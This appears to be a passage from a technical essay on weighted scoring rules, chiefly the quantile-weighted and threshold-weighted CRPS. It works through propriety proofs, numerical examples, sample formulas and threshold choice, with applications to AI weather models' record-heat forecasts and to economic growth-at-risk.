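Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and wrote that the restricted error should not be the only criterion. They added a comparison on cases where both the physics model and an AI model had forecast a record, and another that counted false alarms as well as misses. Both supported the main result, so selection by outcome may not explain all of it. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the first comparison for heat on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record*, and found that the winner depended on which of two reconstructions of the actual weather they took as the truth.

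Selection by outcome undermines one of the arguments in the record-breaking study. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models underpredicted heat records by more when the records were broken by a wider margin, and took this as strong evidence that the models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather. These models are trained to produce a single number close to the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even an ideal forecast of the average would underpredict outcomes selected for being extreme, and that the error tends to grow as the selection gets stricter. The error also grows in the growth example, where the correct average forecast is always 2 per cent. That forecast is on average 3.05 points too high in years with growth below zero, and 4.75 points too high in years with growth below −2 per cent.

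Biegert and colleagues instead converted each model's single-number forecasts into probability distributions and scored all cases with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, ranked as the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. The distributions were fitted to the same data used for scoring, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contain rather than how useful the raw forecasts would be.

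Newer AI systems issue many forecasts, like ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, so an evaluator can score their probabilities directly. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 2 with the physics ensemble on two-day-ahead forecasts of heat well beyond the previous local record. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 61 per cent better, but its ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse on only the cases where such heat occurred. The physics ensemble had forecast these events about eight times as often as they happened, which improves its score when they happen and worsens it only if the evaluation includes the other cases.

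There were only 28 such events, many of them probably from the same heatwaves, and the ordinary CRPS also covers parts of the distribution that the weighted score leaves out. The eightfold excess may also be partly due to the data used as the truth. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used a different reconstruction of the weather, counted heat records of any size, and found that the same physics ensemble predicted records too rarely. They set their thresholds from earlier decades and scored every case in 2022. WeatherNext 2 had a 24 per cent better Brier score than the physics ensemble for record heat three days ahead.

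## Calculating the quantile-weighted CRPS

An evaluator can score every year and still emphasise the lower tail by attaching the weight to the quantile levels of the forecast instead of to the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan's quantile-weighted CRPS, or qwCRPS, takes the quantile form of the CRPS and multiplies the quantile score at each level by a weight v(α):

qwCRPS(F, y) = ∫ v(α) QS(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

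where QS(α) is the quantile score at level α, with its factor of 2. A weight of 1 at every level gives back the ordinary CRPS.

The weight can have any shape as long as it is never negative and doesn't depend on the forecast or the outcome. To see that the score is then proper, let G be the distribution the forecaster believes in. At each level, the quantile of G gives the best expected quantile score, so for any other report F

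E QS(α) under the report G ≤ E QS(α) under the report F

Because v(α) is nonnegative, the inequality still holds after multiplying both sides by v(α) and integrating over all levels. The honest report therefore has the best expected qwCRPS. If v is positive at almost every level, the score is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, because any other report gets some quantiles wrong, which worsens its expected score.

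The theorem against weighting scores by the outcome doesn't apply here, because every outcome counts towards the score at every quantile level. If a forecaster sets the 5 per cent quantile far too low, each good year adds a penalty of 0.1 per unit of distance between that quantile and the outcome.

A similar-looking score can lose this protection. *DeepLévy* (2026), which introduces a forecasting method for volatile series such as Bitcoin returns, reports a "Tail-CRPS". This score uses the threshold form of the CRPS, but integrates only below the forecast's own 10 per cent quantile and above its own 90 per cent quantile. It isn't proper, though the paper acknowledges only that it isn't strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster puts just over 10 per cent of the probability on an absurdly low value, just over 10 per cent on an absurdly high one, and the rest in between. Both integrals then cover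 only regions beyond those two values, so the forecaster gets a perfect score of zero for every outcome between them. The paper defends its comparison on the grounds that all methods face the same rule, but that doesn't help if the rule rewards the wrong forecast. The qwCRPS would penalise the same forecaster at every low quantile level for the distance between the outcome and the absurdly low value.

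### The standard weights

Most applications choose from a short list of weights. *Tail forecasts of inflation using time-varying parameter quantile regressions* (Pfarrhofer, 2021) uses the first five in this table, and Biegert and colleagues use the last.

| Emphasis | Weight v(α) | Weight at α = 0.05 | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CRPS) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower tail | (1 − α)² | 0.90 | 0.25 |
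| Upper tail | α² | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Both tails | (2α − 1)² | 0.81 | 0 |
| Centre | α(1 − α) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Levels below τ only | 1 if α < τ, otherwise 0 | 1 if τ > 0.05 | 0 if τ ≤ 0.5 |

Two of the first five scores can be calculated from the other three. Since (1 − α)² + α² + 2α(1 − α) = 1, the lower-tail score, the upper-tail score and twice the centre score add up to the ordinary CRPS. The score for both tails equals the CRPS minus four times the centre score. These relations can be used to check published figures. In Pfarrhofer's results for US inflation three years ahead, the benchmark model scores 0.43 in each tail and 0.19 in the centre, and 0.43 + 0.43 + 2 × 0.19 = 1.24, which matches the unweighted score in the same table.

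The choice of weight can change which model ranks best. *A Roof Over Risk* (Szendrei, Vágó and Varga, 2026) forecasts Hungarian house prices with three sets of explanatory variables. One quarter ahead, a model built around housing supply had the best unweighted score, 0.806 against 0.842 for a fuller model that also included credit and housing subsidies. The fuller model had the best score with the lower-tail weight.

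### A worked example with five quantiles

Suppose two forecasters each state five quantiles of next year's growth, in per cent. Forecaster A's quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Forecaster B's are −4, 0, 2, 3 and 5, which are lower than A's at the first two levels and the same at the rest. Growth is 2 in an ordinary year and −3 in a crash.

At the 0.05 level in a crash, A's quantile is 2 points above the outcome, so its quantile score is 2 × 0.95 × 2 = 3.80. B's quantile is 1 point below the outcome, so its score is 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. The same calculation gives the other entries.

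| Level | A, ordinary year | B, ordinary year | A, crash | B, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.32 | 0.48 | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Mean with weight (1 − α)² | 0.117 | 0.227 | 1.649 | 0.812 |

The last row is the average of the five scores after each is multiplied by (1 − α)², which is 0.9025, 0.5625, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0025 at the five levels.

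A scores better in ordinary years and B in crash years, so the ranking depends on how often crashes occur. Without weights, B scores 0.16 worse than A in each ordinary year and 1.04 better in each crash year. If crash years make up a share p of all years, B has the better average score when 1.04p exceeds 0.16(1 − p), or when p is above 13.3 per cent. This threshold falls only to 11.7 per cent with the weight (1 − α)², but to 7.5 per cent if the 0.05 level alone counts.

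If crashes come in one year out of ten, A's 5 per cent probability for growth of −1 or worse is half the true frequency. A still scores better, both without weights and with the standard lower-tail weight.

### How far the weights reach into the tail

The weight (1 − α)² emphasises the lower tail only mildly. For a correct normal forecast, only about 3 per cent of the expected score comes from levels below 0.05, and about 18 per cent comes from levels above the median. The 3 per cent share is three times the share under the ordinary CRPS, but still small for a lower-tail score.

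We can also judge a weight by the single number a forecaster should report under it. If all the forecast's quantiles equal the same number, the score with weight (1 − α)² is 1/2 for each unit the outcome falls below that number and 1/6 for each unit it rises above it. The best single number under this 3 to 1 penalty is the 25 per cent quantile, which few risk managers would choose as their measure of a bad outcome.

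The next table compares sharper weights, again for a correct normal forecast. The same shares apply to the penalty for a small error that shifts all the quantiles equally.

| Weight | Share from levels below 0.05 | Share from levels above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| (1 − α)² | 3.1% | 18% |
| (2α − 1)² | 4.0% | 50% |
| 1/α | 13% | 23% |
| 1 for α < 0.25, otherwise 0 | 5.9% | 0 |
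| 1 for α < 0.10, otherwise 0 | 29% | 0 |

The weight for both tails gives the worst 5 per cent of levels a larger share than the lower-tail weight does, because it reduces the centre's share so much. But half of its score still comes from the upper half of the distribution, so it is a poor choice for someone who cares only about losses.

The weight 1/α, which is 20 at the 5 per cent level, suits users who all pay the same for protection. But it makes the score infinite whenever an outcome falls below the lowest value in the forecast distribution, which often happens when the forecast is a set of simulated draws. An evaluator can avoid this by starting the integral at a small positive level such as 0.001.

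Setting the weight to zero above a level τ is simpler. Under this weight, the best single-number forecast is the quantile at level τ/2, so τ = 0.10 focuses the score around the 5 per cent quantile. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses an upper-tail version because the bad outcome for governments planning reception places is a large number of arrivals. It integrates the quantile score over levels 0.90 to 0.999 and reports the result next to the ordinary CRPS. The lower-tail equivalent runs from 0.001 to 0.10.

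With a sharp cut-off, the score is no longer strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same quantiles below τ receive the same score. This is acceptable if the evaluator also reports the ordinary CRPS.

The choice of weight determines how much the score changes when a forecaster wrongly declares that growth can't fall below −1.29 per cent. That mistake raises the expected CRPS by 0.1 per cent, the expected score with weight (1 − α)² by 0.3 per cent, and the expected score that counts only quantile levels below 0.05 by about 10 per cent.

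### Computing the score from a full distribution

If the forecast distribution has a known quantile function, the integral is easy to approximate numerically by averaging v(α) times the quantile score over a fine grid of levels α, such as 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995. These levels are the midpoints of 1,000 equal steps, so they avoid 0 and 1, where the quantiles may be infinite.

For a normal forecast and a cut-off at τ there is an exact formula. Let w = (y − μ)/σ, and let z be the standard normal quantile at level τ. If w is at or above z, then

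qwCRPS = σ[τ²w + 2τφ(z) − Φ(√2 z)/√π]

If w is below z, the score has a second part, 2σ[φ(w) − φ(z) − w(τ − Φ(w))]. With τ = 1, the two parts sum to the formula for the ordinary CRPS. For the growth forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 and a cut-off at 0.05, the score is 0.009 for an outcome of 2 and 0.092 for an outcome of −3. These scores are much smaller than the usual CRPS because the integral covers only a twentieth of the levels. Dividing by τ gives the average quantile score over those levels and doesn't affect any comparison.

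Sometimes the distribution function F is easier to compute than its quantiles. The CRPS is a weighted area between F and the step at the outcome, and multiplying by v(α) just changes the weight at each height. Adding up the vertical strips for the weight (1 − α)² gives

qwCRPS = ∫ H(F(z)) dz to the left of y + ∫ ½(1 − F(z))⁴ dz to the right of y

with H(p) = p² − (4/3)p³ + ½p⁴

### Computing the score from a sample

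For a forecast that consists of simulated draws or an ensemble of model runs, Biegert and colleagues give an exact formula. Sort the M draws from lowest to highest, x₁ to x_M. The lowest draw is the forecast quantile for all levels up to 1/M, the second lowest for levels between 1/M and 2/M, and so on. For a weight that counts only levels below τ, let a_m be the smaller of m/M and τ, with a₀ = 0. Then

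qwCRPS = 2 Σ [1{x_m ≥ y}(a_m − a_{m−1}) − ½(a_m² − a_{m−1}²)](x_m − y)

summed over all M draws. Draws that lie wholly above the cut-off drop out, because a_m and a_{m−1} are then equal. If the draws have unequal probabilities, the running total of those probabilities replaces m/M. With τ = 1, the formula reduces to the standard one for the CRPS of an ensemble.

For example, suppose a forecast has ten draws, and the three lowest are −4, −1 and 0. The cut-off is 0.25 and the outcome is −2. The cut-off includes the two lowest draws and half of the third, so a₁ = 0.10, a₂ = 0.20 and a₃ = 0.25.

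| Draw | Bracket | Distance x_m − y | Contribution, times 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.005 | −2 | 0.020 |
| −1 | 0.085 | 1 | 0.170 |
| 0 | 0.03875 | 2 | 0.155 |

The score is 0.345. The seven higher draws play no part, wherever they lie.

For the weight (1 − α)², a_m = m/M and the sum includes every draw. A draw above the outcome contributes its distance from the outcome times ½[(1 − a_{m−1})⁴ − (1 − a_m)⁴]. A draw below the outcome contributes its distance times H(a_m) − H(a_{m−1}), with the same H as before.

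Small samples make every forecast look worse, especially in the tail. If the M draws come from the true distribution, the expected ordinary CRPS exceeds that of the full distribution by a fraction 1/M, which is 5 per cent for 20 draws and 10 per cent for 10. For the quantile-weighted score, with a normal distribution and a cut-off at 0.05, the excess is 21 per cent for 20 draws and 53 per cent for 10. In both cases this score depends entirely on the lowest draw, which represents all the levels below 0.05. An ensemble of 10 would therefore score much worse than one of 20 even if both came from the same perfect model. The evaluator should compare samples of equal size or ask for many more draws. A statistical model can usually produce a few thousand in little computing time.

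### Grids and conventions

Many economic studies estimate only a handful of quantiles and replace the integral with a sum. This requires choosing which levels to include, how to weight them, what to divide the sum by, and whether to keep the factor of 2. The table shows results for several combinations of these choices, all applied to the same correct standard normal forecast.

| Calculation | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weight (1 − α)² | Share of the weighted score from the 0.05 level |
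|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.564 | 0.172 | – |
| 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, sum divided by 19 | 0.591 | 0.179 | 5% |
| Same 19 levels, sum divided by 20 | 0.562 | 0.170 | 5% |
| 5 levels (0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95), sum divided by 5 | 0.496 | 0.157 | 24% |
| Same 5 levels, trapezoid rule | 0.527 | 0.158 | 12% |
| 9 levels from 0.10 to 0.90, sum divided by 9, no factor of 2 | 0.309 | 0.093 | 0 |

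The same forecasts could be scored as 0.591 in one paper and 0.309 in another, and a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the second forecaster was far better. Dividing the sum of the 19 scores by 20 comes closest to the exact value because it allows for the low expected scores at the ends of the scale, which the grid leaves out.

All these conventions are in use. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, use the 19 levels, keep the factor of 2 and divide by 19. Szendrei and colleagues estimate every tenth percentile, leave out the factor of 2 and take a plain average for their unweighted score. Pfarrhofer uses five unevenly spaced levels, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. The weighted scores in that paper's main table fit a trapezoid rule without the factor of 2, which would make the equally weighted scores, which stand in for the ordinary CRPS, about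 half its usual size. The quantile scores printed below them seem to include the factor.

When a study reports the ratio of one model's score to another's, as Caldara and colleagues do, constant factors cancel but the effect of the grid doesn't. The trapezoid rule joins the scores at neighbouring levels with straight lines and takes the area underneath, so each level counts in proportion to the gap around it. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) recommends it for unequally spaced levels because a plain average gives too much weight to regions where the levels are crowded together. This is right if the aim is to approximate the integral. In the example of forecasters A and B, part of the plain average's tail emphasis came from the choice of levels. Switching to the trapezoid rule raises the crash frequency above which B scores better from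 13.3 to 16.8 per cent without quantile weights, and from 11.7 to 14.7 per cent with (1 − α)².

Using trapezoid weights instead of a plain average can reverse a published ranking. In Pfarrhofer's forecasts of US inflation one quarter ahead, the lower-tail score of the quantile regression model is 2 per cent worse than that of a simple benchmark. The wide gap between quantile levels 0.10 and 0.50 gives the median a large trapezoid weight, so the median accounts for 42 per cent of the benchmark's lower-tail score, and the 5 per cent quantile for less than 5 per cent. With a plain average of the same five weighted scores, the quantile regression model would be about 7 per cent better than the benchmark.

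A grid that starts at 0.05 also leaves out everything below that level. The forecaster who ruled out growth below −1.29 has the correct quantiles at all 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, and so gets the same score as a perfect forecaster. With nine levels starting at 0.10, an error confined to the worst tenth of the distribution would not affect the score. Adding levels such as 0.01 and 0.025 helps only if the forecaster has a sound way to estimate those quantiles, and a quantile regression on a few decades of quarterly data has very few observations that far into the tail. An evaluator who can't get credible quantiles below 0.05 can still use the grid, but should describe the result as a score for the lower part of the distribution, not for disasters.

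For others to reproduce a score, a study has to state the quantile levels, the weights (including any trapezoid factors), the divisor, and whether the quantile score includes the factor of 2. Reporting the score that the same formula gives a simple reference forecast, such as the historical distribution, also makes scores from different papers roughly comparable.

### Quantiles that cross

When a forecaster estimates each quantile separately, the estimates can cross. For example, the 5 per cent quantile may be −1.0 and the 10 per cent quantile −1.2, which no distribution allows. Szendrei and colleagues note that crossing often results from scarce data. Pfarrhofer estimates the quantiles independently and warns of the problem, but didn't encounter it in the inflation data.

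The qwCRPS formula still produces a number when the quantiles cross, so the problem is easy to miss. Szendrei and colleagues describe three remedies. The forecaster can sort the quantiles into the right order, fit a smooth distribution to them in each period, or estimate them all together under a constraint that prevents crossing. The first two repair only the final forecasts. The third, which Szendrei and colleagues use, also changes the estimated effects of the explanatory variables.

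Sorting improves the unweighted score whatever the outcome. Suppose the quantiles at levels a and b are in the wrong order by a distance d, with b the higher level. Swapping them lowers the sum of their two quantile scores by 2(b − a)d. In the example above, this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02. With the weight (1 − α)², sorting still always improves the score if both levels are below one third, but it may not at higher levels. If the crossing quantiles are at levels 0.4 and 0.5 and the outcome is above both, sorting makes the weighted score slightly worse.

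In the lower tail, sorting quantiles can improve a forecaster's score but never worsen it, so sorting one forecaster's quantiles but not another's biases the comparison. The fair procedure is to treat all forecasts the same way before looking at any outcome.

### The quantile-score curve

Plotting each forecaster's mean quantile score against the level α shows where two forecasts differ, which a single weighted score can hide. The area under each curve is that forecaster's average CRPS, and multiplying the curve by v(α) before taking the area gives the average qwCRPS. Laio and Tamea's plot of the river manager's expense is essentially the same graph.

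In the example with A and B, suppose crashes come in one year out of ten.

| Level | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.35 | +0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

B is better at the 0.05 level and worse at the 0.25 level. The 25 per cent quantile should be 2, because growth is 2 in nine years out of ten, and A's value of 1 is closer to it than B's value of 0. Even after both are multiplied by (1 − α)², B's disadvantage at 0.25 outweighs its advantage at 0.05, so A gets the better lower-tail score despite understating the risk of a crash. The curve shows why a bank worried about crashes should prefer B.

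Pfarrhofer's US results follow a similar pattern. One quarter ahead, the quantile regression model is 17 per cent better than the benchmark at the 5 per cent quantile and 14 per cent better at the 10 per cent quantile. It is 23 per cent worse at the median and 16 to 17 per cent worse at the two upper quantiles. The two models nearly tie on the lower-tail score, which combines these results, although the quantile regression model clearly forecasts low inflation better and everything else worse.

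If one forecaster's curve is lower at every level, that forecaster wins under every weight v. Biegert and colleagues ran a related check on their weather forecasts by moving the cut-off τ through 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, and the order of the models generally stayed the same. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weight, so an evaluator who chose the weight after seeing the curves could make either forecaster win. The evaluator should therefore choose the weight before computing any scores, based on the decision the forecasts are meant to support.

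## Calculating the threshold-weighted CRPS and choosing between the two

The quantile-weighted CRPS emphasises the low end of each forecast, wherever that end lies. The threshold-weighted CRPS, or twCRPS, emphasises low values of the outcome itself. It takes the threshold form of the CRPS and multiplies the Brier score at each point z by a weight u(z):

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ u(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, with z running from −∞ to ∞

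Matheson and Winkler had already suggested in 1976 that an evaluator might give more weight to regions of interest. Like the qwCRPS, the threshold-weighted CRPS is proper as long as the weight is never negative and doesn't depend on the forecast or the outcome.

The usual weight for the lower tail is 1 below a threshold t and 0 above it, so the integral stops at t.

### Capping the forecast and the outcome

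With this weight, the twCRPS equals the ordinary CRPS computed after capping the forecast and the outcome at t. Capping replaces each value z with min(z, t), so values above t become t and the rest stay the same.

The CRPS depends on the difference between the forecast distribution function and a step function at the outcome. Capping leaves both curves unchanged below t. From t upwards, both equal 1 because no capped value exceeds t. Their difference there is therefore zero, so only the integral up to t remains.

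Capping keeps the good years in the score. If the outcome is at or above t, the score is

K = ∫ F(z)² dz, with z running from −∞ to t

This is the penalty for a false alarm. It doesn't depend on how far above t growth turns out to be, but it rises with the probability the forecast gave to outcomes below t and with how far below t those outcomes were. An evaluator who scored only the bad years would never apply this penalty.

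If the outcome is below t, the score is K + CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(F, t), the lower-tail version of a formula that Taillardat and colleagues derived for large outcomes. Any program that computes the CRPS can therefore compute the twCRPS once K is known. For a normal forecast, with ω = (t − μ)/σ,

K = σ[ωΦ(ω)² + 2φ(ω)Φ(ω) − Φ(√2 ω)/√π]

With a threshold of zero, the growth forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 scores 0.014 in every year without a recession, 0.80 if growth is −1 and 2.69 if growth is −3.

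### A worked example with a threshold at zero

Take the numbers that forecasters A and B stated for next year's growth, but read them now as ensembles of five equally likely values.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | −1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | −4, 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Ensemble capped at 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| twCRPS if growth is 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| twCRPS if growth is −3 | 2.64 | 1.96 |

If growth is 2, the capped outcome is 0. A's capped values are on average 0.2 away from 0, and half the average distance between two random draws from them is 0.16, so the distance form of the CRPS gives 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. The integral gives the same answer, because A's distribution function is 0.2 between −1 and 0, and 0.2² = 0.04. B's distribution function is also 0.2, but over an interval four times as long. B's penalty for the false alarm is therefore four times A's, although both forecasters gave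 a recession the same probability.

B has the better average score if crashes come in more than 15 per cent of years. Under the ordinary CRPS, the same two ensembles have their turning point at 20 per cent. (These frequencies aren't comparable with those for the qwCRPS, where −1 and −4 were quantiles at the 5 per cent level. Here each has a probability of 20 per cent.)

### Truncating instead of capping

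The outcome-weighted CRPS, another proper score for a region, truncates the forecast at t instead of capping it as the twCRPS does. It discards the part of the forecast above t, scales the rest up to a total probability of 1, and applies the ordinary CRPS if the outcome is below t. If the outcome is above t, the score is zero.

Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) compare the two approaches in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*. The truncated score evaluates only how severe the forecaster expected a bad event to be, not how likely they thought it was. In the example, A and B both score zero in ordinary years, but in a crash A scores 2 and B scores 1. B therefore has the better average score however rare crashes are, and a forecaster whose five values were all −4 would tie with B. The truncated score is also undefined when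 no ensemble member lies below t, which happens often if t is extreme.

Adding the Brier score for the event in years when it doesn't occur fixes part of the problem. But A and B would then both score 0.04 in an ordinary year, because the Brier score doesn't measure how deep a false alarm is, and B's was deeper. Allen and colleagues recommend the twCRPS for severe weather, or a related score that is identical to it when the threshold is one-sided. They also note that the twCRPS changes continuously as the outcome crosses t, so a small measurement error near the threshold makes little difference.

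### Other weights and their transformations

Capping is a special case of a general rule. Let v be a function whose slope at z is u(z). Then

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. In other words, the evaluator transforms the forecast and the outcome by v and computes the ordinary CRPS. For the sharp lower-tail weight, v(z) = min(z, t). As scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* explains, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel established this connection and extended the idea to other scores and to several variables at once.

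The proof for a single variable is short. The distance |v(x) − v(x′)| is the total weight between x and x′, or

|v(x) − v(x′)| = ∫ u(z)|1{x ≤ z} − 1{x′ ≤ z}| dz

Let I = 1{y ≤ z}. When we take expectations inside the integral, the first term of the transformed CRPS contributes F(z) + I − 2F(z)I at each z, and the second subtracts F(z)(1 − F(z)). The difference is F(z)² − 2F(z)I + I, which equals (F(z) − I)² because I is 0 or 1.

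A smooth weight lets the emphasis fade gradually instead of stopping at t. Gneiting and Ranjan suggested one minus a normal distribution function, u(z) = 1 − Φ(w) with w = (z − t)/s, where s sets the width of the transition. Its transformation is

v(z) = z − (z − t)Φ(w) − sφ(w)

which is a rounded version of min(z, t). It leaves very low values almost unchanged and moves very high values almost exactly to t. With t = 0 and s = 1, A and B score 0.05 and 0.21 if growth is 2, and 2.59 and 1.85 if growth is −3. The turning point moves from 15 to 17 per cent of years, closer to the 20 per cent of the ordinary CRPS, because the smooth weight still counts some of the region above zero.

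The threshold-weighted CRPS remains proper with this weight because it applies the weight to z, the variable of integration. The weighted likelihood ratio test applied it to the outcome y, which made the score improper.

### Which weights identify the tail

If the true distribution function is G, a forecast F raises the expected twCRPS above its minimum by

∫ u(z)(F(z) − G(z))² dz

With the sharp lower-tail weight, this is zero only if F equals G everywhere below t, and it doesn't depend on their values above t. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call a score with both properties strictly locally proper.

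They note that the twCRPS loses this status if the region is an interval with possible outcomes on both sides, such as growth between −2 and 0. Two forecasts may agree on every probability inside the interval but divide the rest differently, one putting more below −2 and the other more above 0. Their distribution functions then differ throughout the interval, and so do their scores. The twCRPS is still proper in this case, and a user who fears deep recessions may welcome the difference. De Punder and colleagues accept that this information from outside the interval can be useful, but offer a different score for evaluators who want to exclude it. The problem doesn't arise for the lower tail, which has no region beneath it.

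A smooth weight that is positive everywhere makes the twCRPS strictly proper for the whole distribution (given a finite mean), but errors outside the tail then also affect the score. The sharp weight is easier to explain and should be the default unless the user's losses build up gradually around t.

### Bad outcomes or low quantiles

Weighting by threshold and weighting by quantile give the same comparison of A and B. Under a qwCRPS that counts only levels below 0.20, and so only the lowest of the five values, B is again 0.12 worse in an ordinary year and 0.68 better in a crash. The twCRPS and qwCRPS give different comparisons when the whole forecast moves up and down over time.

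Suppose growth is normally distributed, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in calm years and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in turbulent years. Suppose also that a good forecaster knows which kind of year is coming.

| | Calm year | Turbulent year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of growth below 0 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 5 per cent quantile | 1.36 | −3.29 |
| Expected qwCRPS of the correct forecast, levels below 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
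| Expected twCRPS of the correct forecast, threshold 0 | 0.0004 | 0.564 |

If a forecaster shifts every quantile by the same small amount in every year, and nine years in ten are calm, the calm years account for 95 per cent of the resulting penalty under the qwCRPS and 0.04 per cent under the twCRPS. If the errors are twice as large in turbulent years, calm years still account for 82 per cent of the qwCRPS penalty. An evaluator who uses the qwCRPS to find the best forecaster of recessions could therefore pick the one who is best at judging whether the 5 per cent quantile in a calm year is 1.3 or 1.4.

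Biegert and colleagues' main objection to quantile weights is that a low quantile of an unexceptional forecast isn't an extreme outcome, so a score that concentrates on low quantiles may have little to do with extreme events. They call the qwCRPS generally less useful for this reason and put it in an appendix. Allen and colleagues leave it out.

That argument is decisive for heatwaves and floods but much weaker for financial risk. Value-at-Risk and growth-at-risk are themselves quantiles. If a bank sets aside capital each morning according to the 5 per cent quantile of that day's return, a bad quantile forecast leaves it with too much or too little capital even on calm days. The bank also does not need to decide what counts as a disaster. The qwCRPS adapts to the scale of each forecast, which helps when the evaluation covers many portfolios or countries. With a single threshold for all of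 them, the most volatile would dominate the twCRPS.

The choice also depends on the form of the forecasts. Many forecasters issue only a few quantiles. If the lowest is −1 at the 5 per cent level, the forecast doesn't specify how the 5 per cent of probability below −1 is distributed, and the evaluator has to assume a shape for the tail before computing the twCRPS. Small ensembles, however, favour the twCRPS. For M independent draws from the true distribution, the expected twCRPS exceeds that of the full distribution by a fraction 1/M at any threshold, which is 5 per cent for 20 draws. The corresponding excess for the qwCRPS with a cut-off at 0.05 was 21 per cent.

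The two scores also differ in a way that the weather literature doesn't cover. The forecaster in the earlier example has the growth distribution right, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, except for declaring that growth can't fall below −1.29.

| Score | Region that counts | Increase in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| twCRPS | Growth below 0 | 0.7% |
| twCRPS | Growth below −1.29 | 2.7% |
| twCRPS | Growth below −3 | 0.3% |
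| qwCRPS | Levels below 0.10 | 2.8% |
| qwCRPS | Levels below 0.05 | 10% |
| qwCRPS | Levels below 0.01 | 106% |

Moving the threshold further into the tail eventually makes the twCRPS more lenient towards this error, because the Brier scores it integrates rise little when a forecast calls a rare event impossible. If growth has probability p of falling below a given point, forecasting a probability of zero raises the expected Brier score there from p(1 − p) to p, or by a fraction of roughly p. The qwCRPS becomes stricter, because the distance between the stated quantile and the true one keeps growing. Observing the difference at a cut-off of 0.01 would take a very long record, but an evaluator who mainly fears that forecasters cut off the tail has a reason to prefer the qwCRPS.

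The choice between the two scores usually depends on whether the user loses anything from a wrong 5 per cent quantile in a year when even that quantile is comfortably good. The qwCRPS suits a user who does, such as a bank that sets capital every day, and the twCRPS suits one who doesn't, such as a finance ministry that needs to prepare for recessions. When only quantiles are available, the ministry may have to use the qwCRPS anyway, and should then look separately at the periods that began with high forecast risk.

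### Fixing the threshold in advance

The best threshold comes from the decision the forecast informs. For growth, it may be zero, or the rate below which a government would breach its debt rule. For a portfolio, it may be the loss that would exhaust a capital buffer, written as a negative return. If no such figure exists, a common practice, described in scoringrules, is to use a fairly extreme quantile of past outcomes.

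The past data used to set the threshold must predate the forecasts. Biegert and colleagues, for example, scored forecasts for 2020 using thresholds they set separately for each place from weather data for 1979 to 2019. If the threshold is a quantile of the outcomes being evaluated, it depends on the outcomes it helps to score. In the extreme case where t equals the outcome y, the twCRPS is the integral of F² up to y, so any forecast that lies wholly above the outcome gets a perfect score of zero. In a long sample each outcome moves the threshold only slightly, but using earlier data avoids the problem entirely.

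The threshold may change over time. De Punder and colleagues require only that the region be known when the forecasts are issued and be the same for every forecaster. A bank can lower its threshold after raising capital, and an economist can recompute a historical quantile each quarter as new data arrive. Whether the threshold is fixed or moving affects what counts as extreme. Biegert and colleagues used two sets of thresholds. One set was fixed for the whole year, so a heat threshold was much easier to cross in summer. The other was based, for each month, only on the same month in the past. Under the second set, an unusually warm January counts as extreme, although few people would need a warning about it.

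A threshold can also be too extreme to separate the forecasters. If none of them gives any probability to outcomes below t, they all score zero when the outcome y is above t, and t − y when it is below. Biegert and colleagues had the same problem at high thresholds when they turned the single-number forecasts of two weather models into distributions using only earlier observations. Those distributions couldn't extend beyond the range of past observations, so both models received identical scores at record thresholds.

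Rankings can change between nearby thresholds, as Taillardat and colleagues found in a simulation about large outcomes. One of their forecasters always issued the long-run distribution, and another exaggerated every forecast by half. The first could have ranked above the second by reporting only scores at thresholds above roughly the 96 per cent quantile. Taillardat and colleagues conclude that forecasters shouldn't choose the threshold.

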